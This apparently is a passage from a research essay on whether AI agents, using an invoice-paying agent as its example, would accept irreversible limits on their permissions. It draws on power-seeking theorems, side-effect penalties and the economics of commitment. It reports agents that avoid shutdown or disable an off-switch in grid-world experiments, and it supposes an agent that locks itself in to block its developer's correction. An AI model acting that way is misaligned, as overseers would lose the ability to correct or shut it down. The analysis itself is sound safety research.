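To answer Thorstad, someone would have to show that slightly different training would have given the agent different aims. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* offers a partial answer by counting the settings of a training process, such as the rewards it gives. Suppose every setting that leads to a choice from a set A has n distinct rearrangements that lead to a choice from a set B. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the settings favouring B then outnumber those favouring A by at least n to one.

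One of their examples is a simple learner in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. It tries five opening moves, estimates the reward from each and settles on the best. For any one move, at least four times as many reward settings favour one of the other four as favour that move. If the invoice agent learned its first command this way, and one of five commands surrendered its permission, at least four times as many reward settings would favour a command that kept the permission as would favour the one that surrendered it.

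However, the same count applies to every other command, including any that preserves the agent's options. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder at the start. A learner that only compares opening moves will usually choose a different move, while an agent that plans for long-run results will usually climb down, because most goals require it to be alive. The four-to-one count is therefore not evidence about irreversibility unless training shapes the agent's choices among long-run results.

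Whether the reasoning describes a learning agent depends partly on what the agent can discover. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for video games, never gets out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no change of reward can teach it to leave. Turner and Tadepalli then imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms. It can get a key by staying in the first room or a sword by leaving. If the key is worth more, it may stay, but if the two rewards are swapped, it leaves. Likewise, an agent that never finds out in training that surrendering a permission is permanent cannot learn to avoid surrendering it for that reason.

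Turner and Tadepalli expect that better training methods will be easier to redirect towards different results and will therefore produce stronger tendencies of this kind. They call this speculation and note that a trained agent need not adopt its reward function as its goal.

Krakovna and Kramár (2023), as summarised by Clark, considered only goals compatible with an agent's training, and argued that an agent that has learned one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument is formal, not experimental, and it assumes that the agent learns such a goal. Clark also cites POWERplay, a 2022 toolkit that measures power-seeking incentives in small simulated worlds. Clark considers it an open question whether the most advanced trained systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

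Counting only the goals that fit an agent's training is more informative about one-way limits. If designers reward the invoice agent only for paying bills, most of the goals it could have learned will probably make the payment permission useful, so it may be more reluctant to give that permission up permanently than an agent with random desires. If training also included many offers of permanent limits and rewarded the agent for accepting suitable ones, most of the goals that fit will favour accepting suitable limits. The observer therefore needs to know whether training included such offers and which responses it rewarded.

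### Agents built to value open options

Some designers put a preference for keeping options open directly into an agent's objective. They can do this in at least three ways, and each treats an irreversible restriction differently.

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later perceives. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as

𝔈 = max over p(a) of I(S; A).

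Here A is the agent's action, S is what its sensors register afterwards, and p(a) is the probability of each action. I(S; A) is the mutual information between S and A, the average amount of information the action gives about the result. The maximum is over every possible p(a), so it reflects what the agent could do rather than what it will do. If each action has one definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results the agent can produce.

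Suppose the invoice agent can pay a bill today, pay it at the end of the month, draft a payment or leave the bill alone. These four possible results give it two bits of empowerment. Without permission to pay, it can reach only two of them, so it has one bit. Halving the number of results always removes one bit, but losing two results out of 16 would remove only about 0.2 bits.

Salge and colleagues also define empowerment over several steps. If the agent could recover its permission and still make a payment within those steps, giving up the permission would not reduce its empowerment. A one-way limit reduces empowerment by the full bit, even over many steps. An agent that maximizes empowerment therefore has a reason to avoid one-way limits and an equally strong reason to remove limits already in place. Salge and colleagues warn that such an agent will not seek a desired state if that state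 leaves it with little empowerment.

Relative reachability penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, introduced it to stop agents from doing needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Let R(x; y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is the highest expected value of γ^N that the agent can achieve, where N is the number of steps the journey takes and γ is a discount factor. If s is the agent's current state and s′ is a baseline state, the penalty is

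d(s; s′) = (1/|𝒮|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) - R(s; y), 0),

where the sum runs over every state y and |𝒮| is the number of states. The designer multiplies d by a weight β and subtracts it from the agent's reward. Because of the zero in the formula, only losses count.

One model of the invoice agent has six states: ready to work with the permission, ready without it, and one final state for each of the four results. With the permission, the agent can reach any other state in one step. If it gives up the permission permanently, it can no longer reach three of the six states, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the penalty is about 0.5. If it can recover the permission in one step, the penalty is about 0.005. With no discounting, reversible changes carry no penalty, so the measure deters only irreversible steps.

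Attainable utility preservation, introduced by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most the agent could achieve for auxiliary goal i if it takes action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent maximizes

R(s, a) - λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅),

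where R is its main reward and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The bars mean that gains count as well as losses. Turner and colleagues' idea is that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if the designers have specified its main reward wrongly. In small grid worlds, they found that five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to prevent damage. Turner later applied the method to more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life.

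Suppose the invoice agent has two auxiliary goals. The first depends on the payment permission and is worth 10 with it and 1 without it. The second needs only drafting and is worth 10 either way. If the agent permanently gives up the permission, the penalty before weighting is 9/20, or 0.45. If it starts without the permission and the owner makes a single offer to restore it, the penalty for accepting is 9/11, or about 0.82. The penalty is larger for regaining the permission because the formula divides by the total value the agent could achieve by doing nothing, which is lower when it starts out restricted.

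If the offer stayed open, the penalty for loosening the limit would nearly vanish, because an agent that did nothing today could still loosen it tomorrow. Attainable utility preservation therefore deters an agent more from taking a temporary chance to regain a permission than from using a command that is always available.

| Measure | Tightening for good | Tightening reversibly | Loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
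| Empowerment | Lowers the score | No loss if the agent can recover within the horizon | Raises the score |
| Relative reachability | Penalty | Little penalty, or none without discounting | No penalty |
| Attainable utility preservation | Penalty | Little penalty | Penalty if the chance would otherwise pass |

The measures also differ when an agent exchanges some permissions for others. If the invoice agent gave up two payment options and gained two ways to reconcile accounts, its empowerment would stay the same, and Krakovna and colleagues criticise the measure for this. Relative reachability would penalise the loss without counting the gain, while attainable utility preservation could penalise both.

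Designers usually fix λ, the penalty weight in attainable utility preservation, in advance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting it while the agent operates, to control the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. If λ rose after a run of bad outcomes, the agent would also face a larger penalty for surrendering a permission, perhaps just when its owner most wanted it to do so.

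### How the baseline changes the penalty

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both compare what the agent did with a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues examine three.

A starting-state baseline uses the situation in which the agent began. In one of their grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, many states become unreachable, so an agent with this baseline takes the sushi off the belt. If the invoice agent's owner decided to withdraw the agent's payment permission, the same baseline would give the agent a reason to stop the owner, even though the agent hadn't caused the loss.

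An inaction baseline is the situation that would have arisen if the agent had never acted. The owner's decision would have gone ahead anyway, so the agent avoids no penalty by preventing it. But this baseline can lead an agent to undo its own work. In another grid world, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Similarly, an invoice agent could collect a bonus for tightening a reversible limit and then loosen the limit.

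If the limit is irreversible, the agent cannot return to the baseline and is penalized at every later step. In the six-state example, an agent that gives up its permission and then stays put incurs a penalty of about 0.5 per step, for a discounted total of about 50 with a discount factor of 0.99.

A stepwise baseline compares the agent's latest action only with doing nothing at that step. The agent then receives a penalty of 0.5 when it tightens the limit and none afterwards. Under the inaction baseline, the total penalty for the same one-way limit is 100 times as large, so a designer who chooses that baseline for other reasons could discourage self-restriction far more than intended.

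The baseline alone does not determine whether the agent will accept a limit that someone else imposes. A penalty that counts only losses does not penalize the agent for blocking its owner, because blocking leaves the agent with more options than doing nothing would. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments with the inaction baseline, agents with loss-only penalties disabled an off-switch, while agents whose penalties counted changes in both directions left it alone. Turner and colleagues found the same contrast using a stepwise baseline. With the starting-state baseline, Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the switch alone, but Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it.

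Turner and colleagues wanted an agent that would accept shutdown but have no incentive to shut itself down. An invoice agent built on this principle would let its owner revoke its permission to make payments but would be reluctant to give up that permission on its own. Such an agent is easier to correct, but it is a poor choice for a designer who relies on the agent to tighten its own limits.

Designers can avoid this reluctance by making the agent value other people's options instead. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) add to an agent's reward an estimate of how well others will be able to do after it has finished. In one example, an agent delays everyone else by carrying a shared tool long after it needs it. Counting those delays in its reward gives the agent a reason to put the tool back. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment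 and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) likewise measures a human's empowerment, given how a robot behaves. An invoice agent with this kind of objective would lose something by giving up an unused permission only if its owner did too.

### Agents whose goals favour being limited

Gallow proves that if an agent can care about which act it performs as well as about the results, then for every act, including permanently giving up a permission, infinitely many possible desires make that act the best choice. An agent might want only to prepare accurate drafts, and the payment permission might distract it. Or it might want its owner to approve every payment, and value being unable to pay without approval.

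Such an agent will tighten without hesitation only if it also expects its goal to keep favouring the limit. If no possible news would make it want the permission back, it expects to lose nothing by tightening, so it will tighten as soon as there is anything to gain, whether or not it can undo the limit.

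## When does irreversibility make a limit more attractive?

An agent can have good reasons to give up a permission permanently, even if it may later want it back. Other people may reward a limit only if it is permanent, the agent may distrust its own later choices, or staying unrestricted may do harm that nobody can repair.

The two-period example shows how strong these reasons must be. To the invoice agent, tightening permanently was worth 1.4, waiting for news was worth 2.4, and a reversible limit was worth 3.4. The agent will tighten permanently now if something raises the value of doing so, relative to waiting, by more than 1. It will prefer a one-way limit to a reversible one only if permanence itself adds more than 2. If permanence adds between 1 and 2, the agent accepts the one-way limit but would rather have a reversible one.

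### Rewards for being unable to back out

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him if he says $16,000 is his limit, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total. A seller who knows about the bet can see that the buyer would walk away from that price, but only if the buyer cannot cancel the bet.

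The invoice agent might gain in the same way from its firm's insurer. Suppose the insurer offers a discount worth r on payment-fraud cover if the agent permanently gives up payments this month. It offers no discount for a reversible limit, because the agent would lift that limit after bad news and expose the insurer again. Tightening permanently is then worth 1.4 + r, so the agent tightens now if r is above 1. If r is above 2, it prefers the permanent limit with the discount to a reversible limit without one.

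The discount is less effective if the insurer will make the same offer next month. An agent that waits can then collect the discount after good news, so waiting is worth 2.4 + 0.6r. The agent therefore tightens now only if r is above 2.5. The insurer also has to believe that nobody else will lift the limit. If the firm's owner can restore the permission with a signature, the agent's inability to restore it does little to reassure the insurer.

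### Committing too soon

The same rewards can push agents into binding themselves before they know enough. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent usually gives in to a credible threat, so whoever commits first can largely control what it does. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, but if both drivers do this, they crash.

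In this argument, which agent comes first depends on what each agent knows, not on when it commits. An agent that learns of a rival's commitment before making its own has to adapt to it, so learning can make the agent worse off. The prospect of learning more then becomes a reason to commit early instead of a reason to wait. All the agents would do better if they all thought for longer before committing, but each gains by committing while it still knows little.

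Suppose the invoice agent considers permanently giving up the ability to pay before delivery, to make a supplier deliver on credit. The other prospects are the same as before. The commitment is worth an extra 3 if the supplier's agent gives way. But that agent may already have given up the ability to ship before payment, in which case the firms cannot trade and the invoice agent's firm loses 20. If the chance of this is c, tightening now is worth 1.4 + 3(1 - c) - 20c, or 4.4 - 23c, which is better than waiting only if c is below about 9%.

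Kokotajlo gives a more dramatic example. Two advanced AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who tries to bully them, but they use different formulas for dividing gains fairly. A request that seems reasonable to one is bullying to the other, and when they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

The most sweeping commitment of this kind is to become updateless. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best on its initial beliefs, even when it later learns something that makes another action look better. Kokotajlo compares this to making a whole set of commitments at once. A real agent cannot work out everything that follows from what it knows, so it has to decide how long to think before binding itself. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless soon after learning of the idea, and was later glad to have had no way to make the resolution binding.

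It remains unsettled how serious the problem is, and Kokotajlo is not certain that it is a big one. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 essay about artificial superintelligence, originally argued that an agent could resist such influence by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw. The essay now claims only that the proposal could keep a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. An agent that commits without looking at its rival avoids being influenced, but it also cannot foresee a conflict between their commitments.

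### Distrust of later choices

In Strotz's models, a person's earlier and later selves have conflicting preferences. The standard modern version is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which David Laibson popularised in 1997. It multiplies every payoff after the present period by a factor β, between 0 and 1, on top of ordinary discounting.

Grenadier and Wang (2006), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, illustrate present bias with apples. A person prefers two apples in 101 days to one in 100 days, but one apple today to two tomorrow. Suppose she multiplies the value of anything she gets after today by β = 0.4, and ordinary discounting is negligible. The two distant apples then count as 0.8 and the single one as 0.4, so she plans to wait for two. When day 100 comes, the single apple counts as 1 and the two apples still count as 0.8, so she takes the one. If she foresees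 this, she has a reason to bind herself a day in advance.

An AI agent can have the same problem without being impatient. Planted instructions can cause it, and so can a change in the agent's goals, for example because a developer retrains the agent or because it stores misleading notes in its memory.

Suppose the agent has a probability m of being corrupted by next month. A corrupted agent would keep the payment permission, or restore it if it could, regardless of the news about suppliers, and would misuse it at a cost of 20. Waiting is now worth 2.4(1 - m) - 20m, or 2.4 - 22.4m, so the agent prefers an irreversible limit to waiting if m is above about 4.5%. A reversible limit is worth 3.4 - 22.4m, because a corrupted agent would lift it. The agent prefers the irreversible limit to the reversible one if m is above about 8.9%.

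An agent that distrusts its future choices is judging them by its present goals, which may be the faulty ones. If it expects its developer to correct those goals, the same distrust gives it a reason to protect itself against the correction. Giving up a payment permission does little to block such corrections if the owner can restore the permission, but a lock that also binds the owner could do a lot to block them.

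### How much flexibility to keep

An agent that distrusts its later choices may still need to respond to news that only its later self will have. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study this trade-off for a person who divides her money between spending c now and savings k. How urgently she needs money now is θ, which she learns only when the time comes and which nobody else can check. In advance, she wants to maximize the average of

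θU(c) + W(k),

where U and W measure what she gets from spending and from saving. When she chooses, she maximizes

θU(c) + βW(k).

Dividing the second expression by β shows that a later self with need θ makes the same choice her earlier self would make with need θ/β. If β is 0.8, the later self treats every need as 25% more urgent than her earlier self would.

The earlier self can use this to decide which options to remove. Let θ̄ be the greatest need that could arise. A later self whose need is above βθ̄ wants to spend more than any real need would justify, so there is no point in leaving her a choice. Amador and colleagues prove that the best arrangement starts removing choice at a somewhat lower level of need, θₚ. Every later self whose need is above θₚ has to save the same amount. The best arrangement therefore always includes a minimum level of savings.

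When the threshold lies inside the range of possible needs, θₚ/β equals the average of all needs above θₚ. In other words, the minimum is what the earlier self would choose if she knew only that the need was above the threshold. If needs are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, the rule gives these results:

| β | Threshold θₚ | How often the minimum binds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 50% |
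| 0.6 | 0.64 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | Always |

A minimum-savings rule is sometimes all she needs. Let F(θ) be the probability that the need is at most θ, and f(θ) the density of needs at θ. Amador and colleagues show that a minimum with complete freedom above it is the best arrangement exactly when

F(θ) + (1 - β)θf(θ)

never falls as θ rises to θₚ. This holds whenever the density does not fall, as in the table, and for most distributions if β is close to 1.

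The condition fails if the density drops steeply somewhere below the threshold. Forbidding a band of spending levels there would then be an improvement. People who would have chosen a level inside the band must move to one of its edges. Those who move down save more, which the earlier self welcomes, and those who move up save less. Because the density drops steeply, more of these people start near the lower edge, so the gains outweigh the losses.

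For the invoice agent, the counterpart of minimum savings is a permanent cap on payments, below which it keeps full discretion. If false messages made every payment look 25% more urgent than it was, and real urgency were spread as in the table, the best cap would restrict the agent half the time. Real attacks are more likely to be rare and extreme than constant and mild, so this result is at most a rough guide to where to set the cap. The reason for having a cap applies better to real attacks, since an agent has little use for discretion over sums that no genuine bill would require.

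The cap has to last as long as the agent's judgment is in doubt. Amador and colleagues suggest that a saver could achieve the same result with an illiquid asset, which pays the usual return but can't be spent until the later period. They extend their results to many periods, assuming that each period's need is independent of the last. Halac and Yared drop that assumption in a study of rules for governments tempted to overspend. Their version is closer to the invoice agent's position, because a firm that is short of time or cash this month will often be short next month too.

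### Present bias and the timing of permanent steps

Present bias doesn't always make an agent commit sooner. Grenadier and Wang add present bias to McDonald and Siegel's model of irreversible investment, replacing the firm with an entrepreneur. The entrepreneur's present self lasts for a random length of time and applies an extra discount to anything that arrives afterwards. A naive entrepreneur believes that later selves will follow the current plan, while a sophisticated one knows that they won't.

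If the project pays out all at once, both naive and sophisticated entrepreneurs invest earlier than one without present bias, because the present self wants the payoff before a later self takes over. The sophisticated entrepreneur invests even earlier than the naive one because she also expects her later selves to choose badly.

If the project pays out gradually, both entrepreneurs invest later, and the naive one waits longest. They delay because the present self still bears the cost, while much of the benefit goes to later selves and counts for less.

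The table below applies their model to the earlier base case, with an interest rate of 4%, volatility of 20% and no expected growth. Payoffs to later selves count half as much, and each self lasts 12.5 years on average. As before, the bars depend only on the ratios between the rates.

| Agent | Bar if the benefit comes at once | Bar if the benefit comes gradually |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 2.0 times the cost | 2.0 times the cost |
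| Present bias, naive | 1.68 | 3.10 |
| Present bias, sophisticated | 1.67 | 3.00 |

A limit's benefits are mostly gradual, since it prevents a little expected harm every day. A present-biased agent is therefore likely to put off a one-way limit for longer than a patient agent would, even if it knows about its bias. An immediate reward, such as the insurer's discount, would have the opposite effect. An agent's distrust of its later selves is a much clearer reason to commit early when it worries that they will misuse a permission than when it simply wants to put off the burden of the limit.

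### Harm that nobody can undo

In the two-period example, an agent that waited lost only a month's benefit. The loss can be far greater if something irreversible happens during the wait. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, study a regulator deciding whether to control pollution in a lake. The regulator can lift controls if it learns that the lake was in no danger, but if it does nothing and the lake passes a critical point, controls may come too late. The trout may never return, even after the water is clean, because another species has taken their place.

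A regulator who values open options then has a reason to act early. News about the lake is useful only while there is still something to save, and early controls keep the regulator able to act on it. An agent that wants to keep its options open can have the same reason to tighten a limit, if an accident would close off more options than the limit does.

Climate policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. Firms cannot easily recover money they spend on cleaner equipment, which favours waiting, and greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, which favours acting. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) gives an example with a different pollutant that also accumulates. A policy costing $2 billion would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton of accumulated pollution does $20 of damage a year, and in ten years this figure will change permanently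 to $10 or $30, with equal probability. The interest rate is 4%, and 2% of the accumulated pollution disappears each year.

Acting now has a net present value of $0.5 billion. Even so, it is better by $87 million to wait ten years and act only if the damage turns out to be high. Longer-lasting pollution can reverse this choice. So can a recoverable policy cost, but only if people can get back more than about 75% of it:

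| Change to the example | Better choice | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wait | $87 million |
| Only 1% of the pollution disappears each year | Act now | $162 million |
| 90% of the cost is recoverable if the policy ends after ten years | Act now | $98 million |

Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive in this example. When Pindyck widens the possible damage to $0 or $40 a ton, keeping the average the same, the advantage of waiting rises to $506 million, even though the worst case is worse. As the bad news principle implies, only the low figure counts against acting now.

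Lasting damage does not always justify early action. Charles Kolstad in 1996, and Alistair and David Ulph in 1997, found that its effect on today's decision depends on whether people would later want less pollution than they could reach by stopping all emissions. If bad news would only make them want to cut future emissions, they could still do so after polluting today. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, reports that the irreversibility of policy costs often has the larger effect, and re-examines that finding for damage that begins at an avoidable tipping point.

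The invoice agent also faces a tipping point if one successful attack could empty the firm's account. Suppose staying unrestricted this month adds a probability q of losing 100 to the risks already in the example. Waiting is then worth 2.4 - 100q, and the agent tightens now if q is above 1%. If the bank could recover 90% of a stolen payment, the loss would be 10, and the agent would tighten now only if q were above 10%.

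Such small probabilities are hard to estimate, and an agent will wait if it puts the risk at 0.5% but tighten the limit if it puts it at 2%. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) finds a similar difficulty in environmental policy. Not knowing where a tipping point lies suggests acting earlier and more strongly, but it doesn't show by how much.

The risk of a disaster is a reason to tighten a limit quickly, but not to make it permanent. A reversible limit would prevent the same loss this month and would still be worth 3.4, compared with 1.4 for the one-way limit. An agent that has only the one-way limit will use it if the danger is great enough.

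### Regret against the value of being bound

These cases fit a single rule. Let R be the expected regret from being bound, which is the probability of bad news multiplied by the loss it would then bring. Let g be what the agent gains from being restricted until the news arrives, whether or not the limit is permanent. Let b be what it gains only because the limit is permanent. Then the agent

- prefers a reversible limit to a one-way limit if R > b;
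- waits instead of tightening a one-way limit now if R > g + b.

Irreversibility therefore makes a limit less attractive when the expected regret, R, exceeds the value that binding itself adds, b. It also delays the limit when R exceeds b plus g, the gain from being restricted in the meantime. In the two-period example, R is 2, g is 1 and b is 0.

| Addition to the example | The agent tightens now if | It prefers a one-way limit if |
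|---|---|---|
| A reward r for tightening permanently this month | r > 1 | r > 2 |
| A probability m that a corrupted agent misuses the permission next month | m > 4.5% | m > 8.9% |
| A probability q of losing 100 this month while unrestricted | q > 1% | Never |

Several reasons can together lead the agent to tighten now, even if none would be enough alone. For example, with a reward of 0.5, a 1% chance of corruption and a 0.5% chance of the large loss, g is 1.5 and b is about 0.72. Their sum is above 2, so the agent tightens now. Because b is below 2, it would choose a reversible limit if its owner offered one.

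## What do people and firms do when a commitment cannot be undone?

An agent prefers an irreversible limit to a reversible one only if it expects the benefit of being bound to outweigh the regret. Some savers seem to value being bound that much. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits*, ran two online experiments with 1,045 US adults, varying how hard it was to undo a commitment.

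In the first experiment, 495 people decided how to split $50, $100 or $500 between two accounts, and a lottery then determined which sum they received. The liquid account paid 22% interest a year and allowed withdrawals at any time after the first week. The commitment account restricted withdrawals until a date the saver chose, at most a year away. Savers could not later change the date or move money between the accounts. A random draw determined whether early withdrawal carried a 10% penalty, carried a 20% penalty or was prohibited. The interest rate on the commitment account also varied. The table shows the average share of the money that people put into it.

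| Early withdrawal | 21% interest | 22%, the same as the liquid account | 23% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% penalty | 27.6% | 38.9% | 58.2% |
| 20% penalty | - | 44.8% | 61.1% |
| Not allowed | - | 56.0% | 59.9% |

When the two accounts paid the same interest, people committed more money under stricter rules. The ban drew significantly more money than either penalty, though the difference in deposits between the two penalties could be due to chance. Replacing the 10% penalty with the ban raised deposits about as much as an extra percentage point of interest did.

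The second experiment, with 550 new participants and equal interest rates, gave a similar result. When people could use only one restricted account, they put in 46% of their money if it charged a 10% penalty for early withdrawals and 54% if it banned them. When they could use both accounts, they put 34% into the stricter one and 16% into the milder one.

Some participants may have used the commitment account because they thought the researchers wanted them to. That could explain why they committed any money when both accounts paid the same interest. It doesn't easily explain why participants given stricter rules committed more, since each person in the first experiment saw only one version. Beshears and colleagues attribute the increase to people who know they are prone to present bias. These savers avoid committing money they expect to withdraw early at a penalty. A higher penalty makes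 them less likely to withdraw early, so they can safely commit more.

### Who the strict account deters

The flat results at 23% interest suggest that strictness also deterred some people in the sample. Someone who has no present bias, or doesn't realise she has it, gains nothing from being bound. If the commitment account pays no extra interest, she should put nothing into it, however strict it is. If it pays more, she may use it despite disliking the restriction.

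A deposit of $100 held for a year earns about $1 more in the commitment account, while a 10% penalty for early withdrawal costs about $10. For a saver who does not want to be bound, the deposit is worthwhile only if the chance that she will need the money early is below about 9%, or about 5% with a 20% penalty. Beshears and colleagues infer that savers like her deposited less as the rules became stricter, which offset the larger deposits of people who wanted to be bound.

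The table allows a rough estimate of this deterrent's strength. Replacing the 10% penalty with a ban raised deposits by 17 percentage points at equal interest but by only 2 points with the premium. If people who wanted to be bound reacted the same way in both cases, everyone else must have withheld about 15% of all the money because of the ban. The figure may be lower, because the premium may already have persuaded those who wanted to be bound to commit most of what they could.

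People could also respond to a ban on early withdrawal by committing for a shorter time. With the interest premium, account users chose a date 228 days away on average if early withdrawal carried a 10% penalty, but 186 days away if it was banned. At equal interest, the averages were almost the same, at 209 and 214 days respectively. This is weak evidence that irreversibility leads people to restrict themselves less, since it comes from one of many comparisons, and a measure that combines the amount and length of the commitment shows no clear difference.

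An invoice agent with stable goals and no fear of manipulation resembles the savers who were attracted by the interest. It would accept a one-way limit only in return for some other benefit, and would want more of that benefit the harder the limit was to undo. An agent that distrusts its later choices is more like the savers who preferred the ban. But even those savers risked only small windfalls for at most a year, which is much less than giving up a permission forever.

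Field evidence is mixed, partly because the savings accounts studied differed in several ways at once. *Self Control and Commitment* (2015), an earlier version of the paper by Beshears and colleagues, describes a Kenyan study in which more people used a savings box when they held the key than when a research officer held it. But people could spend the money in the officer's box only on preventive health products, so they may have disliked that rule rather than giving up the key. In Uganda, 44% of students took up an account that locked their savings until the end of the school term. More of them used it when it paid out in cash than when it paid out in vouchers for school supplies.

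Beshears and colleagues also tested a softer rule, which let savers withdraw early if they said they had a financial emergency. Nobody checked these claims. Savers put 45% of their money into this account, significantly less than the 54% that others put into an account that banned early withdrawals. The easy way out made the commitment less popular, perhaps because people expected to use it. The same exit would appeal to an agent that trusts its later judgment.

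### Why commitments are still rare

Few businesses sell strict accounts, which is surprising if they are so appealing. In *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, Laibson, who also worked on the savings experiments, notes that hardly any such commitments have reached the market without the involvement of behavioural economists or their students. He uses a model to show that present bias alone may give people little reason to bind themselves.

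In the model, a woman has to do an hour-long task. What it costs her varies from day to day, with every value within s dollars of an average m equally likely, and she learns each day's cost before deciding whether to do the task. Each day she leaves it undone costs her L. She multiplies all costs after today by β, the measure of present bias, and so does the task only if today's cost is at most

c* = β(L + V),

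where V is the total cost she expects from tomorrow onwards. Before the first day, she can commit herself to doing the task that day, whatever it costs. If the commitment is free and she understands her own bias, she makes it when L lies between

[s - (1 - β)m] / (2 - β) and [s + (1 - β)m] / β.

If L is lower than this, she prefers to wait for an easier day. If it is higher, she will do the task on the first day even without the commitment.

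Laibson sets the present-bias parameter β at 0.7 and the average cost of doing the task at $20, about an hour's wage. In the main example, the task's cost ranges from $0 to $40 and each day of delay costs $5. The agent does not commit, because commitment would be worthwhile only if a day's delay cost between about $10.80 and $37.10.

In the model, she can expect a total cost of $15.97 if she does not commit. A person with no present bias would expect $15.00, so procrastination costs her only 97 cents. Committing would cost her $20, because she might have to do the task on an expensive day.

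Uncertainty about future costs is therefore a strong reason to stay free. If the task's cost ranged only from $10 to $30, waiting for a cheap day would save her less. Staying free would then cost her $21.18, and she would gain $1.18 by committing.

Even a small setup cost can outweigh this gain. Laibson supposes that arranging the commitment costs $5, including the trouble and any fee. When the task's cost ranges from $0 to $40, the commitment is never worth more than about $1.98 to her, however much delay costs, so she doesn't buy it. Laibson finds that she would buy it only if the task's cost hardly varies or if it varies by about $160 either side of the $20 average.

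People who underestimate their bias see even less reason to commit. If the woman in the same example expects her future β to be 0.85, she thinks the commitment is worth at most 46 cents. As the β she expects approaches 1, the range in which she would commit shrinks to zero.

Two features of Laibson's example may not apply to an AI agent. A person may need an afternoon to arrange a commitment, whereas an agent can surrender a permission through a software command with almost no effort. The possible loss can also be far larger than 97 cents, since a manipulated agent could empty an account. The main lesson that still applies is that a commitment loses value when the agent will later have good reasons to vary what it does.

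Experiments support Laibson's point about price. *When Commitment Fails* (John 2018) compares earlier studies and reports that 49% of participants in a study of alcohol use chose payments that depended on staying sober when the choice was free, but only 32% did when it cost them money. In a laboratory study, the share who blocked their own access to a distracting story fell from 38% to 26% when blocking had a price.

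Take-up of free commitments also varies widely. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered Filipino households an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or amount they had chosen, and 28% accepted. John reports that only 11% of smokers accepted a contract under which they would lose their savings if they failed a nicotine test. These figures show that some people want commitment, but not how many of the others declined because it was irreversible. Many may not have wanted any limit at all.

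### People misjudge the commitment they need

The account that Ashraf, Karlan and Yin offered raised average savings by 81%, but half the customers made no deposits after the opening one. Of the 62 who chose to lock their money until they reached a target amount, only six reached it within a year.

John tested a different account with 913 people in the Philippines. A random half could sign up to make regular deposits and pay a penalty to charity if they failed. They chose the savings plan and the penalty themselves. A quarter could instead have an account like the one that Ashraf, Karlan and Yin studied, which required no further deposits. The remaining quarter had only an ordinary savings account.

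Of the people offered an account that required regular deposits, 27% accepted, compared with 42% of those offered an account that limited withdrawals. The regular-deposit offer raised average bank savings by 429 pesos, about three days' wages, while the withdrawal-limit offer raised them by 148 pesos. But 55% of the people who took the regular-deposit account broke their plan and paid the penalty, typically about a day's wage. More than half of them failed right after opening the account. Random misfortunes would have caused failures spread more evenly over time, so John thinks many of these people had chosen a penalty too small to change their behaviour.

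Her model shows how this can happen. Suppose someone earns 1,000 pesos in each of two periods and wants to buy something that costs 1,500 and is worth 1,600 to him. There is a 10% chance in each period that he will lose his income. To buy the item he must save 500 pesos in the first period, and he will do so only if the penalty for not saving is at least

500 - 590β.

Saving costs him 500 pesos now, and he can expect to gain 590 from it later. If his β is 0.6, the penalty must be at least 146 pesos for him to save. If he mistakenly believes his β is 0.8, he will choose a penalty of 28 pesos, fail to save and pay it. Someone who knows that his β is 0.6 will choose a penalty of 146 pesos, or refuse the contract if he thinks the risk of losing his income is too great.

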